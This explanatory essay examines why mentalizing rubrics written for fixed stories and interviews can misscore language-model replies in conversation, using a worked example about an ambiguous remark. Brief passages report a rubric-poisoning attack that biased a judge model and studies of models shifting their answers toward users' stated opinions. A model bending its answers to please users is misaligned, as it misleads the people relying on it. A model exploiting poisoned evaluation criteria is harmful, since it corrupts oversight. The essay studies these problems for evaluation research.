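# Why scoring criteria written for fixed texts can misjudge language models in conversation

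## Rubrics, fixed texts and conversations

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with rules for scoring a text against each one. Teachers mark essays with rubrics, and psychologists use them to turn interviews and stories into numbers they can compare. Over the past few years, AI researchers have started using rubrics to score the responses of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer key.

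Some rubrics are used to score *mentalizing*, which means explaining behaviour by thoughts, feelings, beliefs and intentions. A *criterion*, or scored item, in such a rubric might be "considers more than one explanation". Psychologists wrote many criteria like this for a *static narrative*, a finished text that somebody produced under one fixed instruction and a rater scores as a whole. A chatbot usually works in a *dyadic exchange*, a conversation between two parties in which each turn responds to the one before. What the chatbot writes therefore depends partly on what the other speaker has just asked for. If a criterion doesn't take that request into account, raters may credit or blame the chatbot for something the other speaker did.

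### How raters and judge models apply a rubric

Rubric scoring comes from educational measurement. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) name four properties that distinguish a rubric from a general impression. Its criteria are explicit and in ordinary language, they have a stated relation to one another, each covers something separate, and a rater can check each one independently. Rubrics vary in how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall mark, an analytic rubric yields a mark for each dimension, such as organisation or accuracy, and an atomic rubric divides quality further, into yes-or-no statements. For HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues.

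Human raters normally study the criteria and some marked examples, score the same texts independently, and then compare results. A *judge model* is a language model that scores another model's output. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for this. The software sends the judge model a separate request for each criterion, because a model's judgements of several qualities tend to influence each other when it makes them all at once. The judge model returns a verdict (met, unmet or cannot assess) and a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites evidence. The software then adds the weights of the criteria met, subtracts any penalties and divides by the total positive weight.

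In one demonstration, answers about the causes and effects of the Industrial Revolution can earn 30 points each for causes and effects, 12 for structure and 8 for a criterion labelled "Britain", and lose 15 for errors. An answer that contains errors but meets every criterion except structure would score (30 + 30 + 8 − 15) / 80, or about 0.66. In a test on real student work in college chemistry, a judge model that was given five marked examples matched the human graders on 80.7% of 819 decisions.

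Rubrics are now used to train models as well as grade them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the answers that received higher rewards. A program can check a sum or test code, but not advice about a friend, so developers use rubric scores as the reward for answers like that. According to Chen and colleagues, this practice grew mainly in 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch tried it on a small model and raised its mean rubric score on 81 test prompts from 0.756 to 0.795. However, they had used the same prompts to pick the best version of the model. When a different judge model graded fresh answers, the gain shrank to 0.023, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

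Training also makes mistakes in a rubric harder to undo. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric shifted a judge model's preferences in a chosen direction while its results on standard benchmarks held steady. Replacing the rubric did not remove the bias from a model already trained on those preferences. An accidental error in a criterion could presumably carry over into a trained model in the same way. If a criterion wrongly marks down direct answers, a model trained on it will learn to avoid them.

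### A scale for stories about pictures

The Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale, Global Rating Method, or SCORS-G, is a good specimen of a rubric for static narratives. Clinicians use it to score the stories people tell about ambiguous pictures, typically those of the Thematic Apperception Test, which dates from 1935. ("Object relations" is a psychoanalytic term for how a person pictures other people and their ties to them.) It has eight dimensions:

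- complexity of representations of people
- affective quality of representations, meaning how warm or hostile the story's people and relationships seem
- emotional investment in relationships
- emotional investment in values and moral standards
- understanding of social causality, or why people do what they do
- experience and management of aggressive impulses
- self-esteem
- identity and coherence of self

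Each dimension gets a score from 1 to 7, and 7 is the healthiest.

*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to stories by language models playing personas, each either an anime character or a person with a mental-health profile. The researchers generated new pictures because models can recognize the classic ones. Google's Gemini, for example, identified one by its card number and gave the usual interpretation. For each persona, the model wrote one story about each of eight pictures, covering what was happening, what had led up to it, what the characters thought and felt, and how things might end. A judge model scored each story on all eight dimensions in a single pass, and the researchers averaged the scores across the stories.

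All the storytellers received the same explicit request for thoughts and feelings, so a difference in the request cannot explain why one story is full of motives and another has none. This makes static narratives convenient to score, and a rater who has only worked with such texts has little reason to think about the request.

Wang and colleagues instructed the judge model to "default to 4 (neutral)" when a story offers no evidence on a dimension, and to state that it has done so. This rule is defensible for fixed stories, since a tale about a storm at sea may have no reason to mention self-esteem, and a middling score keeps that gap from pulling the result toward either end. But their prompt, which abbreviates the scale's descriptions, also uses 4 for "adequate but limited", so the score alone doesn't show whether the performance was modest or the evidence was missing.

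Averaging makes the effect larger. Suppose two of the eight stories show outstanding moral seriousness and get 7 each, while the other six give no evidence and get 4 each. The average is (7 + 7 + 6 × 4) / 8, or 4.75. If the judge had left out those six stories, the average would have been 7. Rao and Callison-Burch instead let the judge model answer "cannot assess". The user then decides whether to exclude that verdict from the score, give it no credit, give it partial credit or count it as a failure. Each option assumes something about what missing evidence means, so none is neutral in every setting.

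### Validity and reliability

A *construct* is a quality that a score is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Mentalizing is an example, because a rater sees words on a page and infers the thinking behind them. *Reliability* is the consistency of scores across raters, occasions or versions of a test. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a row is reliable, even if it is always five kilos off.

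*Validity* concerns which conclusions the scores justify. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose writings from the 1980s and 1990s still shape the subject, held that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. A written driving test can be valid evidence that someone knows the rules of the road but poor evidence that they can park. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's reference work, takes the same position. On this view, a rubric's success with picture stories does not establish that it is valid for chat.

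*Construct-irrelevant variance*, one of Messick's two categories of main threats to validity, means differences in scores that come from something other than the construct being measured. For example, difficult vocabulary in a mathematics problem can lower the marks of pupils who can do the mathematics, and a question whose wording gives away the answer can raise scores. Wang and colleagues found a clear case in language models. They gave personas a standard questionnaire on suicidal thoughts, once with no setting and once after telling them that they were in a confidential counselling room and should answer honestly. Of the answers that changed, 88% moved in the healthier direction, although the personas were the same.

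*Construct underrepresentation* is the failure of a measure to cover important parts of the construct, as in a language exam with no speaking component. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this limitation in the test set they built for chatbots. The set contains 100 conversations, each made up of a system message that sets the chatbot's role, one user message and one reply. A judge scores the reply for factual accuracy, helpfulness, naturalness and three other qualities, so for scoring purposes each conversation is close to a fixed text. Rao and Callison-Burch note that such material cannot capture coherence across turns, context tracking, topic management or conversational repair, in which speakers fix a misunderstanding.

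Later statistical work introduced the term *measurement invariance*, which means that a measure's scores have the same meaning in two groups or settings. A reading test has it if native speakers and second-language readers who understand equally well can expect the same score on each item. SCORS-G would have it across stories and chat only if a 5 for complexity reflected the same level of the construct in a picture story as in a reply to a worried user.

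There is a mathematical reason to check this instead of assuming it. Chen and colleagues report a proof that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some possible true standard of quality with which the scores have zero correlation. Even careful drafting therefore cannot produce one fixed rubric that works for every task, though the proof does not establish that stories and chat replies are an example of such a mismatch.

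Researchers can test a rubric's validity by comparing its scores with something outside the rubric. Wang and colleagues compared their results with the depression levels written into 15 personas. Their method identified the correct level for three to six personas, depending on the judge model, while a standard questionnaire identified it for two. The samples are very small, and the method combined SCORS-G with inkblot and sentence-completion tests, so the comparison shows little about SCORS-G by itself.

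### Why raters can agree on the wrong thing

Studies that use human raters usually report how well the raters agreed, often as an *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between raters looking at the same text:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance from rater disagreement)

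An ICC of 1 means that the raters agreed perfectly, and an ICC near 0 means that a score depends almost entirely on who gave it. Versions of the ICC differ in whether they count one rater being uniformly stricter than another as disagreement. If one rater gives three texts 3, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 5 and 7, the ICC for consistency is 1, because both raters rank and space the texts identically. The ICC for absolute agreement is about 0.82, because it counts the one-point difference.

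Studies with yes-or-no or category scores tend to report *Cohen's kappa* instead, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. On one chemistry criterion, the judge model that Rao and Callison-Burch tested agreed with the human graders on 93.1% of answers, but kappa was zero because nearly every student had met the criterion. A judge that passed every student without reading the answers would have done as well.

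Neither statistic can detect an error that raters share. The numerator of the ICC formula includes every difference between texts that raters perceive alike, whatever its source. For example, in a set of chat replies, real differences in mentalizing might contribute a variance of 1, differences in the questions put to the model 3, and rater disagreement 1. If the first two sources are independent, the ICC is (1 + 3) / 5, or 0.8, which most researchers would call good. If every model were given the same question, the 3 would disappear and the ICC would fall to 1 / 2, or 0.5. The raters would be no worse than before, but their earlier agreement was mostly about the effects of the questions.

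The figures in that example are invented, but evidence from AI evaluation points to the same problem. Chen and colleagues warn that raters can agree closely when using a rubric even if its scores have no connection to the outcomes it should serve. Rao and Callison-Burch, whose software calculates several agreement statistics, likewise write that "consistency cannot establish construct validity". Chen and colleagues cite a study that checked rubric scores against business conversion rates, the share of users who took the step a company wanted. Criteria about user trust predicted conversion, but criteria about technical capability did not. In another study they cite, on legal work, rubric scores recovered the ranking of answers by quality with a correlation of only 0.150, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.908 when judges compared answers two at a time. Neither study concerned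 mentalizing, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is in rubrics about other minds.

### Sarah's praise

An episode from MentalLoom helps illustrate these terms. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models this collection of ambiguous social encounters. In the episode, the narrator shares some news with friends. Sarah looks at the narrator and then at the others. "You should be proud of that achievement," she says in a flat voice, and goes back to her drink.

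Sarah may be envious, tired, sincere but undemonstrative, uneasy about praising someone in front of a group, or just trying to be polite. Readers can't tell which from the episode, and Fong and colleagues wrote their instructions so that both a friendly and an unfriendly account would fit.

The request that follows varies. In one version, the user asks the model to "list as many distinct, plausible explanations as you can think of", in a numbered list with one brief sentence for each. In another, at the end of a longer conversation, the user is struggling to leave the matter unresolved and writes, "I need a clear answer before I can stop thinking about it." The user then asks what the model thinks explains Sarah's behaviour and adds that a few sentences will do. A rater applying the criterion "considers more than one explanation" would probably see very different replies to these two requests,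 even though the evidence about Sarah is identical.

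## The argument that a criterion changes its meaning in conversation

Suppose the same model answers the first request about Sarah with a list of five explanations and the second with a single sentence that gives one. A rater scoring whether the model considers more than one explanation would mark the list high and the sentence low, but it would be strange to conclude that the model had become worse at understanding people between the two answers.

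The argument against drawing that conclusion has four premises:

1. Raters who apply a criterion infer a quality of the author from features of the text.
2. When every author gets the same instruction, differences in those features come mostly from the authors.
3. In a conversation, the features also depend on the previous turn.
4. A rubric written for narratives has no place to record that turn.

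Therefore the same score doesn't support the same inference in a conversation as it does for a fixed text. A low score may still be correct, since the model may have settled on one explanation and stopped considering the others, but the score alone isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

### From a text to its author

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, state the first premise as a general point about AI evaluation. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability already has some theory of what that capability is, though people tend to present benchmark results as direct measurements. For the criterion about explanations, the theory is roughly that an author who has several explanations in mind will write them down. That is plausible for a picture story, where the writer has plenty of room and no reason to hold anything back.

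Some criteria don't need a theory like this. A rater might only want to know whether the user came away with more than one explanation of Sarah's behaviour, which concerns the service the user received. The argument applies mainly to scores used to support claims about what a model can do or tends to do. Such claims go further than describing one reply, and *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from the principle that stronger claims need more evidence. The wording of a criterion rarely shows which kind of claim its users want to make.

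The second premise is easier to see if the things that shape a text are written as a sum:

feature of the text = author's general tendency + effect of the request + author's particular reaction to that request + chance

A request's general effect cancels out when a rater compares two models that received the same request, but not when they received different ones. For example, suppose model A usually mentions four explanations and model B three, and a request for a verdict removes two from any reply. If only A is asked for a verdict, A mentions two and B three. B then looks more open-minded, although A would have mentioned more than B if both had received the same request.

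### What the previous turn makes due

The evidence for the third premise comes from research on human conversation, most of it decades older than chatbots. Schegloff and Sacks were sociologists who worked from recordings of everyday talk. Their paper *Opening up Closings* (1973) describes what they called the *adjacency pair*, two consecutive utterances by different speakers in which the first calls for a particular type of second. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or refusal. Once a speaker has recognizably produced the first part, that speaker should stop and the other should supply the second.

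They also argued that only an utterance's position, such as its place after a question, identifies it as an answer, and that no feature of its sound, grammar, meaning or logic is enough. "She was tired" is an answer if somebody has just asked why Sarah sounded flat, but a remark about Sarah if it starts the conversation. A rater who sees the reply without the question therefore lacks the information needed to identify it as an answer.

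In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, an earlier paper on how telephone calls begin, Schegloff (1968) dealt with a problem that also arises when scoring omissions. Countless things are not happening at any point in a conversation, yet people notice only a few of them as missing. For example, if a telephone rings and nobody picks up, the caller notices that there was no answer. Schegloff called this *conditional relevance*. Given the first item, people expect the second, and if it doesn't come, it is "officially absent".

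If a user asks for a list of explanations, a reply about Sarah that offers no alternatives can fairly get a low mark. If the user asks "which one do you think it was?", the reply doesn't need alternatives, so leaving them out isn't a fault. In a picture-story test, every writer gets the same instruction, so the designers of a rubric can decide once how to interpret an omission. In conversation, the right interpretation can change from turn to turn.

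A reply can depend on a turn earlier than the one immediately before it. In one of Schegloff's examples, a speaker asks whether the other has seen Jim yet. The other asks whether Jim is in town, learns that he arrived yesterday, and then says no. That "no" answers the first question, which came two turns before the latest remark. The third premise is therefore more accurate if it covers all the earlier turns that bear on a reply.

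The concept of adjacency pairs covers what type of reply is due but not how much information it should contain. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) addressed that with two *maxims of quantity*: be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and no more informative than that. He gave the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because giving too much information might just waste time. But the excess can also mislead, since listeners may assume it has a point. A user who asks for one explanation and gets all five again could reasonably wonder whether the model is declining to choose.

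How much information a reply needs also depends on what the speakers already share. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this *common ground*, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the partners have in common. Partners add to it as they talk, and they try to keep their combined effort low. In some media, including letters and email, people can reread earlier messages. A chat window allows this too, so a user who wants to see the five explanations again can scroll up.

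Experiments show that common ground strongly affects what people say. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*, had eight pairs of students arrange 12 abstract figures. One student, the director, described each figure so that the other could place it correctly. They did this six times in about 25 minutes, with the same figures in new orders. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". A rater who scored each round for descriptive detail, without knowing about the earlier ones, would wrongly conclude that the students had become much worse at describing things.

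Practice could explain part of that drop. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, separated practice from common ground by giving directors a new partner after six rounds. When the newcomer knew nothing of the earlier conversation, directors went from about 8 words per figure to 30. When the newcomer had sat silently beside them and could see the figures, they went from about 9 to 15. Directors used the most words, about 46 per figure, with newcomers who had overheard everything but had not seen the figures. So the listener had to have been in a position to understand the earlier words, not just hear them. Each condition had only eight groups, but the differences are large, and the directors' own knowledge of the figures cannot explain them.

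### Omission, brevity and commitment

This research suggests three ways an earlier turn could change a model's score without changing its understanding of other people. The model may leave something out because the conversation already contains it, write little because the user asked for little, or commit to one account because the user asked for a verdict. All three are plausible for people, but language models may not behave the same way, and the evidence for each differs.

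Omission has the weakest support. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models that handle text and images played description games similar to those with the abstract figures. The models came close to human performance as listeners, but as speakers they had trouble shortening their descriptions. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) also found that many models add context, qualifiers or restatements when a short answer is enough.

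If models often repeat themselves, fewer of them will lose marks for omissions, but the rubric will then reward repetition, which is a different scoring error. A model that restates all five explanations in every reply will earn the mark for alternatives each time, while one that gives them only once will lose it in later replies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists verbosity and superficial fluency as examples of construct-irrelevant variance.

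It is better established that models shorten their replies when asked. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an instruction to be brief cut the median response of large models from 197 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 78. For multiple-choice questions, the instruction was to give the letter of the answer and one sentence of explanation. Those were factual and reasoning questions, so the result doesn't show what models leave out when they have to discuss a friend's motives briefly. Still, a reply 60% shorter has much less room for alternatives and caveats.

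Commitment is the most complicated of the three. Grice noted that speakers sometimes can't be as informative as the other person requires without saying something for which they lack evidence. A user who demands to know why Sarah's voice was flat puts the model in this position. Grice doesn't give the request priority, and he allows a speaker to opt out openly, for instance by saying that the episode doesn't contain the answer. A request for a verdict may therefore explain why a model committed itself, but it doesn't make the commitment accurate.

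Models' behaviour when they have to choose is also less predictable than one might expect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews studies of forced-choice questions, in which the model must pick from fixed options. It concludes that the format systematically changes what models produce, but that the direction of the change is disputed. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers moved towards randomness after corrections for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects became stronger without the fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. Raters therefore can't adjust for a request to choose just by adding a standard number of points.

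### One reply, scored twice

Suppose a user describes the episode with Sarah and asks for possible explanations, and a model lists the five given earlier, including unease about praising someone in front of a group. The user then asks which one it was and wants a clear one-sentence answer. The model writes, "I think she felt awkward about praising you in front of everyone, so it came out flat." This answer is the third turn, counting the list as the first.

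Raters score the reply on three criteria, with 0 for missing, 1 for partly met and 2 for clearly met. They score it first as a standalone text and then with the two earlier turns in view.

| Criterion | Standalone | Third turn | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers alternatives | 0 | 2, or no score | The list already gave four others, and the user asked for one |
| Marks uncertainty | 1 | 1 | The request added no evidence about Sarah |
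| Links behaviour to mental states | 2 | 2 | The reply explains the flat voice by a feeling |

The score for alternatives should change, but the new score depends on what the raters want to know. If they want to know whether the model has given the user several explanations, the score is 2, because it has. If they want to know whether the model thinks of alternatives without prompting, the right verdict is "cannot assess". They can't judge that from either the reply or the list, because the user asked for one explanation before the reply and for many before the list.

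The score for uncertainty should not change. "I think" is a slight hedge, and the user's wish for a clear answer doesn't make the unease explanation any better supported. The list of five possibilities doesn't convey how sure the model is of the one it chose, even if, as a generous rater could object, someone who has just read the list will not take that choice as a fact. A few more words, such as "though I can't tell from this alone", would have conveyed it.

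The sentence links behaviour to mental states whether or not the rater sees the rest of the conversation. But this link is weaker evidence in the conversation than it would be in a story written to an open instruction. The user asked the model to choose among explanations that were mostly about what Sarah felt, so almost any cooperative reply would have contained such a link. Researchers who score clinical interviews make a related distinction between questions that demand talk about mental states and questions that only permit it.

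The same sentence scores 3 out of 6 (50%) on its own and 5 out of 6 (83%) with full credit for the earlier list. If the raters leave out the criterion they can't assess, it scores 3 out of 4 (75%).

Context doesn't always raise a score, though. If the model had written the same sentence as its first reply to an open question about Sarah, the 0 for alternatives would be fair, because the user would have received only one explanation without having asked for just one. And if the user had asked which explanation was "most likely" and the model had begun with "Most likely", a rater who saw only the reply might credit the model with a hedge it had copied from the question.

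### A story also answers an instruction

One objection is that the argument exaggerates the difference between stories and conversations. A picture story is also a response, because a tester asks for it, and Wang and colleagues explicitly asked their storytellers to include thoughts and feelings. Unlike replies in a conversation, though, these stories all respond to the same prompt.

This is right, so it would be wrong to argue that conversation is a special kind of text to which rubrics cannot apply. The problem is that the requests vary, and evaluators can reduce that variation by giving every model the same ones. Fong and colleagues did so with four scripted user messages. The last three end with the same question and differ only in the lead-in, which changes from "I keep replaying this interaction in my head" to the plea for a clear answer.

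But a script fixes only the user's half of the conversation. By the fourth message, each model is also responding to three of its own replies. A model that began with ten explanations has more to leave out later than one that began with four. Fong and colleagues also sent the final request without the earlier exchange. The evidence about the episode was the same, but the replies expressed less certainty than those that followed the exchange. Standardising only the last question therefore leaves other influences on the answer uncontrolled.

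Another limit applies to stories too. In the sum given earlier, giving every author the same request removes the request's general effect but leaves each author's particular reaction to it. If model A copes well with open instructions and model B with narrow ones, a test with one open instruction will favour A, however carefully the testers administer it. The comparison is fair for that instruction but may not hold for others.

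### When the reaction is the thing to measure

A more serious objection is that the effect of a request may itself be worth measuring. People ask chatbots for verdicts about their friends, often while upset. If a model considers five explanations when invited to but drops them all when a user pleads for certainty, developers ought to know about that weakness. Raters who excused every change that a request could explain would excuse this one too.

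Models differ in how they react. The instruction that shortened large models' answers by 60% shortened those of small models by only 15%. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how far users' opinions sway models' answers, found that the answer format could change an opinion's effect in opposite directions. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of a hedged opinion was 21.7 percentage points when the model answered in its own words and 4.2 when it had to say yes or no. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect of a confidently stated opinion was about 15 points larger when the model had to say yes or no than when it answered in its own words. Such results reflect differences between the models, and a rubric that filtered them out would lose useful information.

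To measure a reaction, a researcher needs at least two requests and a record of which reply followed which request. For *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) put 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models that could answer only yes or no. Parikh worded each choice as a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), with a confident tag ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and with a tentative one ("maybe?"). Each question was asked about both options so that any bias a model had toward one of them would cancel out.

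The tentative tag drew more agreement than the confident one in 103 of the 106 models, by 27.3 points on average. The difference between the confident tag and a neutral question was much less stable. The confident tag lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average when the neutral question was "Is Luna the better choice?", but by only 1.4 when the user also named the other option. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?" and the tagged version matched it, the drop was 17 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement fell from 24% to 4% with the first wording, from 2% to zero with the second, and from 59% to 8% with the third. Someone who saw only the results for the second wording would think the tag hardly affected this model.

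Models that reacted strongly under one wording tended to react strongly under the others. The correlation was 0.79 between the first wording and the second, and 0.56 between the first and the third. So each model has a stable tendency that can be measured, but the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the baseline, which a score for a single reply to a single request doesn't have.

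The objection therefore implies that evaluators should choose requests to suit what they are testing, rather than only correct scores for their effect. To test whether a model can produce several explanations, they need a request that leaves room for them. Testing whether it still expresses doubt under pressure means comparing the same episode with and without the pressure. If a model gets a low mark for alternatives after a user pleads for certainty, evaluators can't tell whether it was unable to produce them or gave in to the pressure. A developer who responded by training the model to list more explanations might be fixing the wrong problem.

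### Giving the judge the transcript

The fourth premise looks the easiest to repair. A rubric for narratives has no place for the previous turn, but an evaluator can still show the judge the whole conversation. Fong and colleagues did this, and their judge model agreed well with two psychologists on the category labels (kappa = 0.82).

The judge can see from the transcript what the user asked for, but also needs a rule for how that should affect the score. Fong and colleagues' rubric labels an explanation as possible, likely or highly certain. The top label covers strong confidence and unqualified conclusions, whatever the user asked for. This suits their study, which tracks how the certainty of the wording changes over a conversation. It would work much less well in a study of whether a model tends to overclaim, because an unqualified sentence gets the same label whether the model volunteered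 it or the user pressed for it.

The reply about Sarah shows what can happen without a rule. Given the same transcript, one judge might credit the model for the list two turns earlier, another might drop the criterion, and a third might score only the words of the reply, giving scores of 83%, 75% and 50%. A study that uses only one of these judges will look perfectly reliable if that judge is consistent. If the judges differ, or if one judge switches between these readings, the transcript adds a source of disagreement that the standalone score didn't have.

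The fourth premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. An evaluator can easily supply the earlier turns, but the criterion must also specify whether earlier content counts and when a missing feature should have appeared. Whether judge models follow such instructions is a separate empirical question, since a judge can see the user's request and still mark the reply as if it were an essay.

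## A human precedent: an interview scale taken into the therapy session

Psychotherapy researchers had this problem years before people began scoring chatbots. In 1998, Peter Fonagy and colleagues wrote a manual for the Reflective Functioning Scale, using "reflective functioning" to mean mentalizing as it shows in speech. They designed the scale for one interview with fixed questions. When other researchers applied it to transcripts of therapy, where the questions change throughout the session, it became hard to tell how much the therapist had influenced a patient's score.

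### The interview and its scale

The Adult Attachment Interview, which dates from 1985, has about twenty questions in a set order, with standard follow-ups. According to Hörz-Sagstetter, Mertens and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in Reflective Functioning During Psychoanalytic Psychotherapies*, interviewees pick five adjectives for their childhood relationship with each parent and support each one with a memory. They also talk about times when they were upset, ill or hurt, about separation, loss and rejection, and about how all this may have shaped their personality. A single score can take up to 15 hours of interviewing, transcribing and coding, according to *Observer-based and computerized measures of the patient’s mentalization in psychotherapy*, a review of 43 studies by Hüwe, Laser and Andreas (2023).

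Coders rate the answers from −1 to 9. Only the odd numbers have definitions, and the even ones cover cases in between. Juan, Amaya and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluando mentalización en sesiones de psicoterapia*, illustrate each level with an answer, summarized here:

| Score | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Negative | Asked whether their parents were good to them, the interviewee snaps that the psychologist should be the one to say |
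| 1 | Absent | Asked about setbacks in childhood, the interviewee replies that all was well and their parents were older than their friends' parents |
| 3 | Questionable or low | "All parents want the best for their children" |
| 5 | Ordinary | My mother looked after us because nobody had done that for her, and she wanted to do better than her parents |
| 7 | Marked | I took my father's distance for lack of love, but I now see a difficulty he can't control, and sometimes I resemble him |
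| 9 | Exceptional | A detailed account of why the parents quarrel, how this affects each sibling differently, and why the speaker stays out of it |

A 5 should be the most common score among healthy people, according to Kanstinger, Zeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective functioning in anorexia nervosa*. Scores of 4 and above require explicit reflection, which coders recognize by four markers:

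- awareness of the nature of mental states, for instance that they are hard to see and easy to disguise
- an explicit effort to work out the mental states behind behaviour
- recognition of how mental states develop
- awareness of mental states in relation to the interviewer

After rating each answer, coders give the whole interview one score on the same scale. They choose the level that fits best instead of averaging the ratings, and they follow rules about how often a score must occur and which scores, mostly negative ones, rule out a given overall score.

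### Demand and permit questions

The manual also sorts the interviewer's questions into *demand questions*, which require talk about mental states, and *permit questions*, which allow it but don't require it. *Intergenerational Transmission of Reflective Functioning* gives "Why do you think your parents behaved as they did during your childhood?" as an example of a demand question and "Could you describe your first separation from your parents?" as an example of a permit question. For scoring, the interview has eight demand questions and fifteen permit questions.

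The type of question determines what a lack of reflection means. *Assessing reflective functioning in prospective adoptive parents* explains that coders always score answers to demand questions but do not penalize an answer to a permit question for lacking reflection. According to Hüwe and colleagues, a permit answer affects the overall score only if it contains explicit reflection or is negative. *Reflective Functioning in Children and Adolescents With and Without an Anxiety Disorder* lists "What did you do when you were upset as a child?" as a permit question. Someone who replies that they went to their room is not penalized, but an equally bare answer about why their parents behaved as they did would get a low score. The rule follows the same logic as Schegloff's example of the unanswered telephone.

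In *Internal structure of the Reflective Functioning Scale*, Taubner, Horz and colleagues (2013) used data from 196 people to examine how each kind of question contributes to the overall score. All but one of the demand questions helped to predict the score, even after allowing for the others. Five permit questions improved the prediction further, so what people volunteer can also be informative. The demand questions were about equally difficult and a single underlying factor accounted for the answers to them, both of which a test designer would want in a set of standard requests.

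But these results partly reflect the manual, because the coders who set the overall scores had read the answers and had instructions to rely mainly on the demand questions. The study therefore doesn't show that demand questions are the better guide to how people mentalize outside the interview.

Some researchers have dropped the permit questions from scoring. In the study of prospective adoptive parents, one researcher scored ten interviews both in full and on the demand questions alone, and the overall scores differed by at most half a point. The team then scored only the demand questions, but its raters still read everything else, partly to check whether the interviewee had explained a mental state more fully earlier on. A rater of the one-sentence reply about Sarah would likewise need to read back two turns to find the list of explanations. A shorter interview has only demand questions,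 ten or eleven depending on the language. Kanstinger and colleagues report correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 between its scores and those from the long interview.

### The scale without its questions

Therapists don't work through a standard list of questions, yet researchers who apply the scale to sessions usually change little in it. Hüwe and colleagues describe two common adjustments. In one, the fourth marker refers to the therapist instead of the interviewer. In the other, coders also score talk about people other than the patient's main attachment figures, such as parents. Neither adjustment replaces the distinction between demand and permit questions. Without that distinction, a patient who says nothing about feelings can get the same low score whether the therapist asked about feelings or about next week's appointment.

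The interview's standard questions also divide the text into *units of analysis*, the passages that each receive one score. Therapy sessions lack these questions, and studies have divided them in different ways. Among those that Hüwe and colleagues reviewed, seven studies used blocks of 150 words, five used each turn by the patient, three used the whole session, two used three-minute segments, and one used thirds of a session. Three did not explain their method clearly. A 150-word block can include the patient's words from both before and after a therapist's question.

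Researchers also disagree about how to turn these scores into one score for the session. Some take the average, some take the highest score, and some adapt the interview's rules. The average will nearly always be lower than the highest score, so results from different studies may not be comparable. Hüwe and colleagues knew of no systematic comparison of the methods.

Some passages in a session contain nothing to score. De la Cerda and Dagnino (2021), in *In-Session Reflective Functioning*, applied the scale to 272 turns by the patient and the therapist in a course of therapy in Chile. They could score only 102 and classed the other 170 as "non-passages". Hörz-Sagstetter and colleagues, who used 150-word blocks, scored every block. Scoring everything can penalize a patient for talk that doesn't call for reflection, such as arranging an appointment. Leaving out turns with nothing to score avoids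 this, but it could also hide a failure to reflect when the therapist has plainly asked for reflection.

In *What's on your mind*, a guide to measures of mentalizing, Janczak explains the difficulty by comparing two measures of a closely related ability. One is an interview that prompts for specific skills, so if a skill is missing, an assessor can attribute that to the person. The other is a scale for therapy sessions and other free talk, where a skill may be missing only because the subject didn't come up.

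### Two patients over 240 hours

Hörz-Sagstetter and colleagues compared the two uses of the scale directly. They followed two women, Ms. A. and Ms. B., through psychoanalytic therapy in Munich. Two raters scored ten sessions from each treatment without knowing which patient or which stage they were reading. The raters agreed closely (ICC = 0.886 on 235 blocks). A separate rater scored the attachment interviews, which took place before treatment, after 240 hours and, for Ms. A. only, a year after therapy ended.

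| | Start | 80 hours | 160 hours | 240 hours | One year after therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. A., sessions | 5 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 6 | – |
| Ms. A., interview | 5 | – | – | 5 | 7 |
| Ms. B., sessions | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Ms. B., interview | 3 | – | – | 4 | – |

The researchers call this "rather good correspondence". They didn't calculate a correlation, which would have meant little with two patients. The scores match exactly in three of the four possible comparisons. The exception is Ms. A. after 240 hours, when she scored 6 with her therapist but still scored 5 in the interview, where nobody helped her.

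Hörz-Sagstetter and colleagues suggest that session scores measure a changeable state that the exchange with the therapist strongly influences, while interview scores measure something closer to a stable trait. They also mention more mundane explanations, such as that the ten sessions may by chance have included little about loss. In the interview, Ms. A.'s reflection broke down when the questions turned to the loss of her grandmother.

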